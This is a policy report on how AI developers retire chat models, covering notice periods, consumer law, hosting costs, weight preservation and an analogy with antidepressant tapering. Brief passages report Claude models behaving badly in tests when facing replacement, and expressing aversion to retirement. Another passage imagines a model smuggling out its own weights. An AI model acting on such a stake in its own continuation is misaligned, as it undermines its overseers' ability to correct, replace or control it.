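During an October livestream, transcribed as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), someone asked whether they could keep GPT-4o for good. Altman replied that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" but wouldn't promise to keep it "till the heat death of the universe".

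The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that Altman promised at the time to keep GPT-4o accessible for paying adults. His answer about GPT-4o was weaker. He also said "yes" to a question that is garbled in the transcript but seems to ask whether adults would get older models back without interference. A hopeful subscriber could easily have taken the two answers together as a promise.

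Altman was more specific about GPT-4.5, which one user called the main reason they paid for the most expensive plan. He said OpenAI planned to keep it "until we have a model that is a huge step forward in writing". In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would retire the model, and didn't say whether any newer model had met that condition.

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI promised in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that any future retirements of ChatGPT models would come "with plenty of advance notice". It gave subscribers three more months with GPT-5, "so people have time to compare and adapt at their own pace", and said that GPT-5's retirement didn't affect other older models, which then included GPT-4o.

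Six days later OpenAI told API developers that it would shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version of GPT-4o tuned for chat, on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat observed that the notice raised questions about how long GPT-4o would stay in ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't answer them publicly until 29 January, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days before the API version shut down. ChatGPT subscribers therefore had 15 days to prepare, compared with 91 for API developers using much the same model.

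In OpenAI's defence, Altman had said from the start that GPT-4o's future depended on usage, so subscribers knew it might not last. But he had also told them in October there were no plans to end it, and OpenAI had thought GPT-5's users needed three months.

### How much notice users actually got

The table counts the days between each announcement and the withdrawal. The last column gives the minimum in the company's current policy.

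| Model and where people used it | Announced | Withdrawn | Days | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | None |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 | None |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 | None |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 | None |
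| GPT-4o in the API, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 183 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o in the API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 in the API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 60 days |

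OpenAI doesn't seem to follow any rule for how much notice it gives before retiring a model from ChatGPT. It gave 90 days' notice for o3, a model for working through hard problems, and 15 for the model that people had publicly begged it to keep. If notice should be longer when users stand to lose more, the second model should have had the longer notice.

Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but now rarely gives much more. It gave more than six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, but between 60 and 62 days in each of the five announcements it made from December 2025 to September 2026.

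OpenAI's notice for the last two GPT-4o versions is about half of what its policy promises. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but OpenAI hasn't said that either applied. It may have treated the models as specialised variants, which get three months. That would be odd, because earlier in the year it gave the May 2024 version of GPT-4o a full six months' notice. A customer started a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum with "without required notice" in the title, and the forum's index shows no replies.

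Ninety-two days is still longer than Anthropic's minimum. But a business that relied on six months' notice has lost half of it, and the last few weeks fall over Christmas and New Year.

OpenAI has also moved up a deadline it had already announced. In May 2026 it told customers that they could start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, but it later changed the cutoff to 15 December, according to Digital Matters. Customers who had planned to start jobs in early January would miss the new cutoff.

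Customers can also misunderstand a notice that arrives on time. Digital Matters explains that most website plugins use the name "gpt-4o-mini" without a date, whereas OpenAI's notice lists only dated versions. The owner of a small website may not know which model a plugin uses, and an owner who does know still has to guess whether the plugin will stop working. On the OpenAI Developer Community forum, one customer asked whether OpenAI was withdrawing a single version of GPT-5 mini or the whole family. Another had received an email about the shutdown of several speech models but couldn't find the shutdown listed on OpenAI's deprecations page.

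### What the law says about endings

Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive, which member states have applied since January 2022, is the closest thing to a consumer right in this area. It covers changes to a digital service that a company supplies over time, and it allows a change that goes beyond keeping the service up to standard only if:

- the contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it;
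- the consumer pays nothing extra; and
- the company tells the consumer about it clearly.

If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access to or use of the service, the company must also give notice "reasonably in advance" in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later, and get back any money paid for the remaining period. The right to cancel does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

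Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT looks like a change of this kind, but it is debatable whether the harm was more than minor. Under the Directive's preamble, that should be judged objectively, based on the purpose of the service and what is normal for services of its type. A translator whose custom GPT no longer produces usable drafts might meet that test, but someone grieving for a companion might not, because the replacement can nominally do everything GPT-4o did. Even if they did, the remedy would be to cancel their subscription, which would not restore the companion.

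Article 19 doesn't specify how many days' notice is reasonable. It protects consumers but not firms that use an API, and it doesn't cover a company closing a whole service. An older EU directive on unfair contract terms offers some help with closures. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except where there are serious grounds.

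In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services, which imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft required providers that take a function offline to handle it properly, with steps such as advance notice and a public statement. It set no minimum notice period and didn't require providers to help users afterwards.

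California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to make clear that the chatbot isn't human where people might be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. It has no rules about ending a service, so an operator could comply with the law and still shut down without notice.

By September 2026 twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common concerns in them: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Notice before a companion disappears isn't among them. Legislators have been active on chatbots in general, introducing nearly 100 bills in 2026, according to the Future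 of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

The newest laws concentrate on children. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists its other main requirements, including risk assessments, a published child safety policy and default settings that only a parent can change. None of these requires operators to warn a child or the child's parents before retiring a companion chatbot.

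New York's S9051B, signed in October 2026, restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that these include simulated emotions and the use of something a child confided the day before. In a memo, the bill's sponsor objects to chatbots that act sad when young users abandon them. The objection is good, but the law may cause some children to lose a companion. Companies that comply will have to remove the warmth and memory those children are attached to, and if they do so overnight, the loss will be much like the one Replika's users experienced in 2023. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring companies to explain the change to existing users beforehand.

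### What drug makers have to do

American law is stricter about medicines. Under section 506C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer that intends to permanently stop making a life-sustaining drug or a drug for a debilitating condition must tell the FDA at least six months ahead and explain why. If it can't give that much notice, it must notify the FDA as soon as practicable. The FDA publishes the information so that physicians and patients can prepare and other manufacturers can increase production.

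The law doesn't require companies to keep producing a drug, and the penalty for late notice is mild. The FDA sends the company a letter, the company has to explain itself, and the FDA normally publishes both the letter and the reply. That is still more than OpenAI faced when it missed its own six-month minimum notice for GPT-4o in the API, since it didn't have to explain itself to anyone.

Few people depend on a chatbot to stay alive, as a person with diabetes depends on insulin, so this comparison doesn't show that chatbot users are entitled to six months' notice. The drug rule also exists partly so that other manufacturers can step in, and no other manufacturer can produce GPT-4o. But the parts of the rule that are easiest to follow would work just as well for chatbots. A developer could state its reason for retiring a model, file the notice with an outside body and publicly explain any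 late notice.

### The costs of long notice

Long notice can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A person who learns in January that a companion will go in July may spend six months dreading it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, started crying when he heard about the retirement, according to The Decoder. An earlier announcement would have brought that moment forward without making it any easier. But people can also use the time. Most of the Soulmate users Jaime Banks questioned tried to save what they could of their companion, though they had only about a week.

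None of the studies of GPT-4o, Replika or Soulmate compares long notice with short, so it isn't clear at what point extra notice does more harm than good. Telling people at launch that the model will be retired should cause much less dread than telling them later, because they aren't yet attached to it.

Notice also gives opponents time to organise. The Decoder reports that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions by the week GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and that one petition demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". Before GPT-5.1's retirement, some users planned to cancel their subscriptions together on its last day, according to a post titled *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*. One critic of GPT-4o, whom VentureBeat calls Terre, thought people resisted its retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them, and saw their campaign as evidence of that problem. That may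 be true of some campaigners, but people also campaign to save services such as libraries and bus routes, so a campaign alone doesn't show that a model was too eager to please.

Short notice doesn't prevent protest. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and faced what Platformer describes as the largest user backlash in the company's history. A company that gives three months' notice may face three months of complaints, but it can also learn from them what users are about to lose while it still has time to help.

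The cost to the developer's freedom to act is more serious. A company that releases models at a steady pace has to keep running roughly this many at once:

models running = how long each model lasts ÷ time between releases

If a company releases a new chat model every three months and keeps each for six months, it runs two at a time. If it promises to keep each for a year, it runs four. Older models need less capacity as people stop using them, but each still takes up chips and engineers' time.

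Notice periods also have to fit how long a model stays available. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat about five and a half months after its release. To give six months' notice, it would have had to announce the removal before releasing the model. A developer that replaces models this fast can promise a long notice period only by keeping each model longer or setting the end date at launch.

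A developer also needs to be able to act quickly when a model is hurting people. Platformer argued after GPT-5's launch that people deserve at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception seems too narrow, because three more months of a model that worsens some users' delusions could be disastrous for them without being a catastrophe on that scale. A wider exception is reasonable if the company has to say publicly when it uses the exception and why. Otherwise the company can use it to excuse any short notice after the fact.

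For ordinary retirements in a general chat app, 90 days seems a sensible minimum. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 about that long in ChatGPT, so that much notice is evidently feasible. It gives users time to rebuild instructions and finish projects, and it gives those attached to the model more than two weeks to adjust. A company that can't manage 90 days would do better to promise 45 and keep to it than to promise a longer period and cut it short.

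### What to say at launch

A developer usually can't know at launch when it will want to retire a model, but it can set an earliest date, as Anthropic does. The launch statement should cover:

- **The earliest end date.** People need a calendar date, because "for the foreseeable future" and "no current plans" tell them almost nothing.
- **The minimum notice in days.** If the app and the API have different minimums, or free and paying users do, the statement should give each one.
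- **The exceptions.** The company should say what would justify shorter notice, who would decide, and that it will publish the reason.
- **How the warning will arrive.** An email and a message inside the conversation will reach more people than a release note. Firms that build on the API should agree to pass the warning on to their own users.
- **What will happen to people's work.** Users should know whether they will keep their conversations, custom instructions and fine-tuned versions, and which of these may behave differently on another model.
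- **What people can do about it.** This includes cancelling with a refund for unused months, and any way of keeping access.

For a model that comes out in January 2027, the version that users see could be as short as this:

> "This model will be available in the app until at least 15 January 2028. After that we may retire it, and we will email you at least 90 days before we do. If we have to act sooner because the model is harming people, we will tell you why. You will keep your conversations, but a newer model may sound different."

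People should see the retirement promise when they first choose the model or create a companion, since few will look for it in the terms of service. A companion app should show it again from time to time. An app for children should also send it to their parents.

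## Keeping a retired model available

Some users will still want the old model after its end date, however much notice they get. A developer can offer them a continuity guarantee, a commitment to keep the model available for a stated time or to stated users. The firmest guarantees aren't always the most useful to ordinary users.

### Forms a guarantee can take

The table starts with the commitments that depend most on the developer's continuing goodwill.

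| Commitment | What a dependent user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Nothing to use now, but the company could bring the model back | It may never do so |
| Access on request | The model, if the company approves an application | The company chooses who gets in |
| Paid legacy option | The model in the usual app, for subscribers | The company can raise the price or end the option |
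| Dedicated capacity | Machines that run the model for one customer | The customer pays for whole machines, busy or idle |
| Fixed period of support | The model until a stated date | It ends on that date |
| Release of the weights or code | A copy that anyone can run | It takes hardware and skill, and the company can't undo it |

A company can offer a retired model again only if it has kept the weights. Storing them doesn't guarantee continuity, though, because nobody outside the company can use a stored model. In *On Deprecations*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Tessera and Janus (2025) argue against retiring models at all. They point out that a company that can bring a model back may still choose not to, and that a relationship doesn't simply resume after a long gap. The second point seems right about companionship, but a translator who has kept a page of instructions could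 probably pick up where they left off.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for six months as a legacy option for paying subscribers. It offers dedicated capacity to API developers only "in some cases" and through its sales team, so businesses can't count on that capacity until they have a contract.

A developer can base a fixed period of availability on what customers have already bought. On 1 September 2026, GitHub (2026) withdrew six models from most of Copilot, its programming assistant. It kept one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers on annual plans, presumably because they had paid for a year in advance. Any company that sells annual plans could likewise keep each model until the last plan sold with it runs out.

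### What Anthropic promised, and what it did for Claude Opus 3

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons to worry about retirement:

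- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers lose the chance to study it.
- In tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement.
- Models might have interests of their own, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic described the promise as a small, low-cost first step that would avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It also committed to interviewing each model about its retirement and recording any preferences, but did not promise to act on them. It was exploring whether to keep some retired models available to the public once it had made doing so cheaper and simpler.

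Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic set out its decisions on 25 February in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. All paying users of its chat app, claude.ai, could keep using the model. Developers could apply for API access, and Anthropic intended to approve applications "liberally". It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for weekly essays, after the model expressed a wish in its interview to keep sharing its reflections.

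Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available because researchers found it interesting and many users, including its own staff, loved it. The company praised the model's honesty and emotional sensitivity, and described it as "prone to philosophical monologues". It said it was not committing to do the same for every future model. It also didn't say how long Opus 3 would stay available, so it could withdraw the model without breaking a promise.

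The announcement was still online with the same terms in October 2026. That is reasonable evidence that the offer stands, though a current list of models in the app would be stronger evidence. Other models have had no such exception. Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as retired in February 2026, and it scheduled Claude Haiku 3 for retirement in April.

Opus 3 has received the most generous treatment of any retired model in this report. But someone attached to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next model to be retired, couldn't have predicted from that treatment whether their model would stay available. Users can't plan for a retirement if the outcome depends on how fond the company is of the model.

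### What it costs to keep one model running

Anthropic writes that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". Each model needs its own chips, so ten models of similar size need about ten times the minimum hardware of one. The relationship is only roughly linear because models differ in size and share some software.

The minimum for one model depends mainly on memory:

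chips needed = (size of the weights + working memory for conversations) ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of GPT-4o and Opus 3, so this example assumes a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At one byte each, the parameters take up 400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Five H100s would hold the parameters but leave no room for conversations, so the company uses a standard server with eight. A second server keeps the model available when the first fails or needs maintenance, which brings the total to 16 chips.

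In mid-October 2026 an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The monthly bill is then:

16 chips × $2.74 × 24 hours × 30 days = about $31,600

The last column of the table adds one engineer to look after the model, at an assumed $25,000 a month.

| People using the model | Hardware per person per month | With one engineer |
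|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3 | $6 |
| 1,000 | $32 | $57 |
| 100 | $316 | $566 |

The example assumes that two servers can handle 10,000 people's messages. With many more users, the company would add servers and the cost per person would level off. When users leave, though, the company still has to load the whole model, so the same 16 chips stay on and the cost per person rises.

In August 2026 Anthropic's cheapest paid plan for individuals cost $20 a month without an annual commitment, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*. At that price, about 1,600 subscribers who used only the old model would cover the hardware, and about 2,800 would cover both the hardware and the engineer. But subscribers also use newer models, so only part of each fee is available for the old one, and the number needed is higher.

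These figures depend on the price of chips. At $3.53 an hour, the median advertised rate that week, the hardware would cost about $40,700 a month. Newer chips may not lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Four B200s could hold the same model, but two sets of four would cost about $54,800 a month. The B200 is much faster, but a few hundred people chatting in the evening can't make use of the extra speed. It is better to run an old model on old chips for as long as they last. After that, engineers have to adapt its software to new ones.

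### Whether the cost is prohibitive

Anthropic writes in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for users, that it would like to keep past models public but can't yet keep them all because of "maintenance overhead and capacity constraints".

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz acknowledges two costs of keeping old models available. The company must keep each model compatible with systems that are always changing. It must also either keep a copy loaded all day, which is expensive, or load one when somebody asks, which is slow and also expensive. Mowshowitz admits to not knowing the total cost even to the nearest power of ten, but still thinks Anthropic should keep its major models available, if necessary at a higher price and with worse performance.

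A developer could save a lot of money by making the old model less available. If the company in the example ran one server instead of two and offered the model for only eight hours a day, the hardware would cost about $5,300 a month, or $5 each for 1,000 people. This assumes that other work fills the server for the remaining 16 hours. Someone who talks to a companion every evening would probably accept the reduced availability, but a business with software running all night couldn't.

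Tessera and Janus go further and argue that avoiding retirement is cheap. They say computing capacity adjusts easily to demand and software accounts for most of the cost. Amazon already hosts Claude models separately on its cloud service, Bedrock, where customers can pay in advance for machines of their own. Tessera and Janus ask why Anthropic doesn't let customers do this with retired models. They also cite traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still received more traffic there than many newer models when Anthropic announced the model's retirement.

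The point about Amazon is a good one, because a customer who pays for whole machines covers the cost of keeping them ready. The claim about demand is weaker, because the company must keep at least one copy of the model loaded, however low demand is. When chips are scarce, even a popular old model that makes money can be worth retiring, if a new model would earn more on the same machines. If most of the cost really is software, the company pays most of it however few people use the model.

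Some people oppose retirement mainly for reasons other than its effect on users. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired. If models have interests, those interests could justify spending more to keep them available than users' needs alone would.

Neither side has published accounts, so the worked example is only a rough guide. Its hardware comes to about $380,000 a year for one model, which a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic can clearly afford. If such a company released four models a year and kept them all, it would be running 20 after five years, at about $7.6 million a year for minimum hardware alone. It might still be able to afford that, but maintaining 20 old models would also take engineers' time away from new ones. The money and time involved are therefore fair reasons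 not to keep every model for ever, but they are weak grounds for retiring one or two that many people love.

### When the company itself closes

A small company may run out of money to keep its promises. Embodied, a Californian company, sold a $799 robot called Moxie that talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024 the company told customers it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie relied on Embodied's servers to hold a conversation, so the robots would soon stop working. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend.

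Embodied then released a partial solution called OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner's home computer do the work of the company's servers. Owners had to install an update on the robot while Embodied's servers were still running, so families who heard too late could miss the chance. Setting it up also took some technical confidence. In its original form, OpenMoxie sent the child's words to OpenAI through the owner's own API account, so the robot still depended on models that OpenAI could retire.

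People experienced similar losses before chatbots. Knox and colleagues mention the mourning ceremonies that people in Japan held for Sony's robot dog AIBO after repairs ended, and the protests in 2013 when Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, a game in which players looked after virtual pets.

Knox and colleagues don't work out what their proposed insurance would cost, but the example above allows a rough estimate. Suppose a companion app has 5,000 users and the same hardware bill, and the policy pays about $189,000 to keep the app running for six months after the company fails. If the company has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the insurer expects to pay out about $19,000 a year, or roughly $4 per user, before its own expenses and profit. That is affordable, but the companies most likely to fail would be the keenest to buy cover, which would raise premiums unless the law required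 every company to have it. The policy would also have to name someone able to operate the app, give them access to its code and passwords, and protect the users' conversations.

Their other proposal, a duty to publish code, is cheaper but gives users less. The duty has to apply before the company gets into financial trouble, because by then creditors may want to sell the code and the engineers may have left. The company could deposit a current copy with an independent agent, who would release it if the service closed. But many companion apps rent their model from a larger company and can't release its weights. Their users might get the app and the character's instructions, but not the model that generated the character's replies.

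Large developers can fail too. Anthropic's promise to keep weights lasts only as long as the company exists, and Mowshowitz suggests that it arrange for someone else to take over if it closes. Tessera and Janus report that Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have offered to help set up a foundation to look after old models. A foundation could store weights for very little money, but to let people talk to the models it would have to pay the same monthly bills as any other host.

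### Releasing the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users no longer depend on the developer's goodwill or survival to keep the model. Running such a model at home is also becoming more practical. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. That model is twice the size of the one in the worked example but needs far less equipment, because one person at home can put up with slow replies and needs no spare machine, whereas a company has to answer thousands of people promptly. Users without the money or skill to run a model themselves could use a firm that hosts it.

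Releasing a retired model's weights can reveal trade secrets about how OpenAI or Anthropic builds its current models. Mowshowitz wants old models kept available but considers it unreasonable to ask companies to release the weights. The company would also permanently lose control of the model. Other people could train away its safeguards, and if evidence appeared a year later that the model was reinforcing some users' delusions, the developer could warn people but not withdraw it.

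Even private storage carries some risk. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic releases a model and then discovers that it is extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. If Anthropic kept the weights, thieves could steal them or the model itself could smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made its commitment. It seems better to keep the promise but make an exception for models that are too dangerous to store. GPT-4o and Opus 3 are far from that dangerous, since anyone can already use far more capable models.

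### The drawbacks of keeping an old model

An old model doesn't improve, since developers eventually stop working on it. Anthropic stops updating its models some time before it retires them, and warns API customers that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable. A translator may like that nothing changes, but someone who turns to the model in a crisis misses whatever the company has since learned about responding to suicidal users. The developer can put newer safeguards around the old model, such as passing certain conversations to a different one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But users tend to notice, and may feel they have lost the model anyway. A model with a record of hurting people needs tighter restrictions than this, if it stays available at all.

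Open-ended access can also burden the people it is meant to help. Knox and colleagues list the lack of a natural ending among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions. They quote a Replika user who had stopped talking to the chatbot for about a day and was troubled by the thought of what would happen to it if the user could never come back. With a fixed period, people at least know when access will end, and the ending isn't their fault.

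Charging for access excludes people who can't pay, and people who are isolated or out of work may be among the most attached to the model. The developer could partly address this by giving free users a small weekly allowance. In the worked example, most of the cost is the same whether or not anyone uses the model, so once subscribers have paid for the machines, the allowance adds little. The developer could limit it to people who used the model before the retirement, so that it doesn't attract new users to a model that is being phased out.

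Keeping an old model running also uses chips that could serve other users. Sixteen H100s are a tiny part of a large company's stock, but Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Subscribers who run into usage limits may wonder why the company reserves machines for a model they never use. Their complaint is fair if the old model has 50 users, but much weaker if it has 5,000 who cover its costs.

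A published rule could deal with most of these problems. For example, a developer could keep every retired chat model that isn't harming people as a paid option for one year, then renew it for six months at a time while at least 3,000 people use it each month. The company would base the threshold on its costs and publish the current count so that users could see when a model was close to being withdrawn. Because the same rule would apply to all these models, access wouldn't depend on which ones the company favoured.

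## What medicine knows about stopping gradually

Even a generous continuity guarantee eventually runs out, and the developer must then end access all at once or in stages. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient stops taking a drug, and they often recommend tapering, or reducing the dose in steps. The case for tapering is much stronger for some drugs than for others. In one large trial, smokers who cut down gradually did worse than those who quit outright.

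### How the body adapts to a drug

A person who takes a drug every day for months usually adapts to it. If the drug calms the nervous system, the nervous system compensates by becoming more excitable, and the two effects partly cancel out. If the person suddenly stops, the nervous system stays too excitable without the drug to calm it. They may become anxious, sleepless or shaky, and with some drugs they may have seizures. This excitability fades in time, and reducing the dose gradually (tapering) lets it fade while the person is still taking some of the drug.

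*Antidepressant Withdrawal and Helping Patients to Stop Safely* (Horowitz, 2022) explains how stopping SSRIs, the most widely prescribed antidepressants, might cause withdrawal symptoms. Nerve cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger, and then reabsorb it through proteins called transporters. SSRIs block the transporters, which leaves more serotonin between the cells, and the receiving cells become less sensitive to it in response. When the person stops the drug, serotonin returns to its old level, but the cells are still less sensitive. Symptoms can therefore last long after the drug has left the body.

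This account is plausible but unproven. The exact biochemistry is "largely unknown", according to *Study protocol* (2023), the plan for a trial of placebos in people coming off antidepressants. Expectations also play a part. Horowitz cites research in which about 10% of people who only thought they might have stopped their antidepressant reported withdrawal symptoms, compared with 40–50% of those who had stopped.

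Adapting to a drug in this way is called physical dependence, and it differs from addiction, which also involves craving and compulsive use. Most people who have trouble stopping antidepressants don't crave them.

### Telling withdrawal from relapse

Someone who feels terrible two weeks after stopping an antidepressant may be in withdrawal, which passes as the body readjusts and may require only a slower taper. They may instead be relapsing, meaning their original illness has come back and may need treatment again.

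Horowitz gives three clues that point to withdrawal. It usually starts within days, whereas a relapse tends to take weeks or months. It often includes symptoms that the person's depression never did, such as dizziness or a feeling of electric shocks in the head. It also tends to clear up within a day or two of restarting the drug. None of these clues is certain. Fluoxetine, for example, leaves the body so slowly that withdrawal from it can start late.

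*Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study which concluded that surges of anxiety and low mood during a taper are generally symptoms of withdrawal. It also suggests that doctors can recognise withdrawal better by tracking physical symptoms alongside mood. The study's conclusion is reassuring for most patients, but a doctor still can't assume that a particular patient isn't relapsing.

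Relapse is also hard to distinguish from withdrawal in clinical trials. Researchers typically take people who have recovered on an antidepressant, switch half of them to a placebo and count relapses. About 40% of those who switch relapse, compared with 20% of those who continue, according to *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* (2024). But many of these trials stopped the drug quickly or abruptly, and depression questionnaires cover sleep, anxiety and mood, all of which withdrawal can disturb. Some of the recorded relapses may therefore have been withdrawal, which would make continued treatment look more protective than it is. Horowitz, Wallis and Moncrieff (2026), in *Continuing antidepressants or not*, argue that flaws in such trials weaken the case for long-term use.

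Researchers can't separate withdrawal from relapse by excluding everyone with withdrawal symptoms, because the same people may have both. *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* (2025) found that withdrawal and depressive symptoms tended to rise together in a study of 103 patients.

### Why the last steps should be the smallest

For years, guidelines recommended tapering antidepressants over two to four weeks, down to the lowest normal dose or half of it, and then stopping. Horowitz and Taylor (2019), in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms*, argue that the last step, from that dose to nothing, is by far the biggest.

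Their argument relies on brain scans that measure occupancy, the share of serotonin transporters that a drug is blocking. Occupancy rises steeply at low doses and then levels off, because once the drug has blocked most of the transporters, an extra milligram has few left to block. Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm (2021), in *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, found this pattern in 17 studies with 294 participants. They describe it with a standard formula:

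occupancy = maximum occupancy × dose ÷ (dose + half-maximum dose)

The half-maximum dose is the dose that produces half the maximum occupancy. For the SSRI citalopram, a maximum occupancy of 92% and a half-maximum dose of 3 mg closely reproduce the percentages in Horowitz's slides. These values give an occupancy of 92 × 20 ÷ (20 + 3) = 80% at the usual dose of 20 mg.

A doctor who wants equal steps in the drug's effect can rearrange the formula to find the right doses:

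dose = half-maximum dose × occupancy ÷ (maximum occupancy − occupancy)

An occupancy of 20% corresponds to a dose of 3 × 20 ÷ (92 − 20), or about 0.8 mg. The table compares four equal cuts in dose with four equal cuts in effect.

| | Equal cuts in dose | Occupancy lost | Equal cuts in effect | Occupancy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 20 to 15 mg | 3 points | 20 to 5.6 mg | 20 points |
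| Second cut | 15 to 10 mg | 6 points | 5.6 to 2.3 mg | 20 points |
| Third cut | 10 to 5 mg | 13 points | 2.3 to 0.8 mg | 20 points |
| Last cut | 5 mg to nothing | 58 points | 0.8 mg to nothing | 20 points |

The last 5 mg of a 20 mg dose accounts for more of the drug's effect than the other 15 mg combined, so equal cuts in dose remove more of the effect near the end of a taper. This fits what some patients report. One told researchers that "the last few beads" in the capsule were the hardest to give up.

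Horowitz and Taylor therefore propose hyperbolic tapering, named after the shape of the curve, in which each cut is smaller than the one before. A simple approximation is to cut the dose by the same proportion each time. Britain's guideline body, NICE, suggests halving it, then cutting by a smaller proportion as the dose gets low. If a person on 20 mg of citalopram halves the dose five times, to about 0.6 mg, and then stops, no step lowers occupancy by more than about 16 percentage points.

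Many patients can cut their dose by only 10% of its current level each month, according to Horowitz. At that rate, going from 20 mg to 0.6 mg would take 33 cuts, or nearly three years. Patients would also need liquid medicine or specially made tablets, since ordinary tablets don't come in such small doses.

The evidence for the curve is better than the evidence for the tapers based on it, but the citalopram measurements at each of the lowest doses came from only two people. Their average occupancy at 1 mg was 16%, whereas the worked example predicts 23%. Sørensen and colleagues found no unequivocal evidence that changes in occupancy cause withdrawal and call for a blinded trial comparing hyperbolic tapers with ordinary ones.

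Most of the support for hyperbolic tapering so far comes from observational studies. In *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants*, van Os and Groot (2023) followed 608 Dutch patients who rated their withdrawal every day while using strips of ever smaller doses. Most had tried to stop before and failed. Their withdrawal was generally limited, though greater in faster tapers, but the study had no comparison group taking equal steps. Horowitz also has a financial interest in the method as co-founder of a clinic that offers it.

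### ANTLER: stopping after years on antidepressants

The ANTLER trial tested what happens when people who feel well stop taking a long-term antidepressant. *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis, Marston and colleagues, 2021) reports on 478 patients recruited from 150 general practices in England. About 70% had taken antidepressants for at least three years. The researchers randomly assigned 238 patients to continue and 240 to stop, and gave everyone identical-looking capsules so that neither patients nor doctors would know who was in each group.

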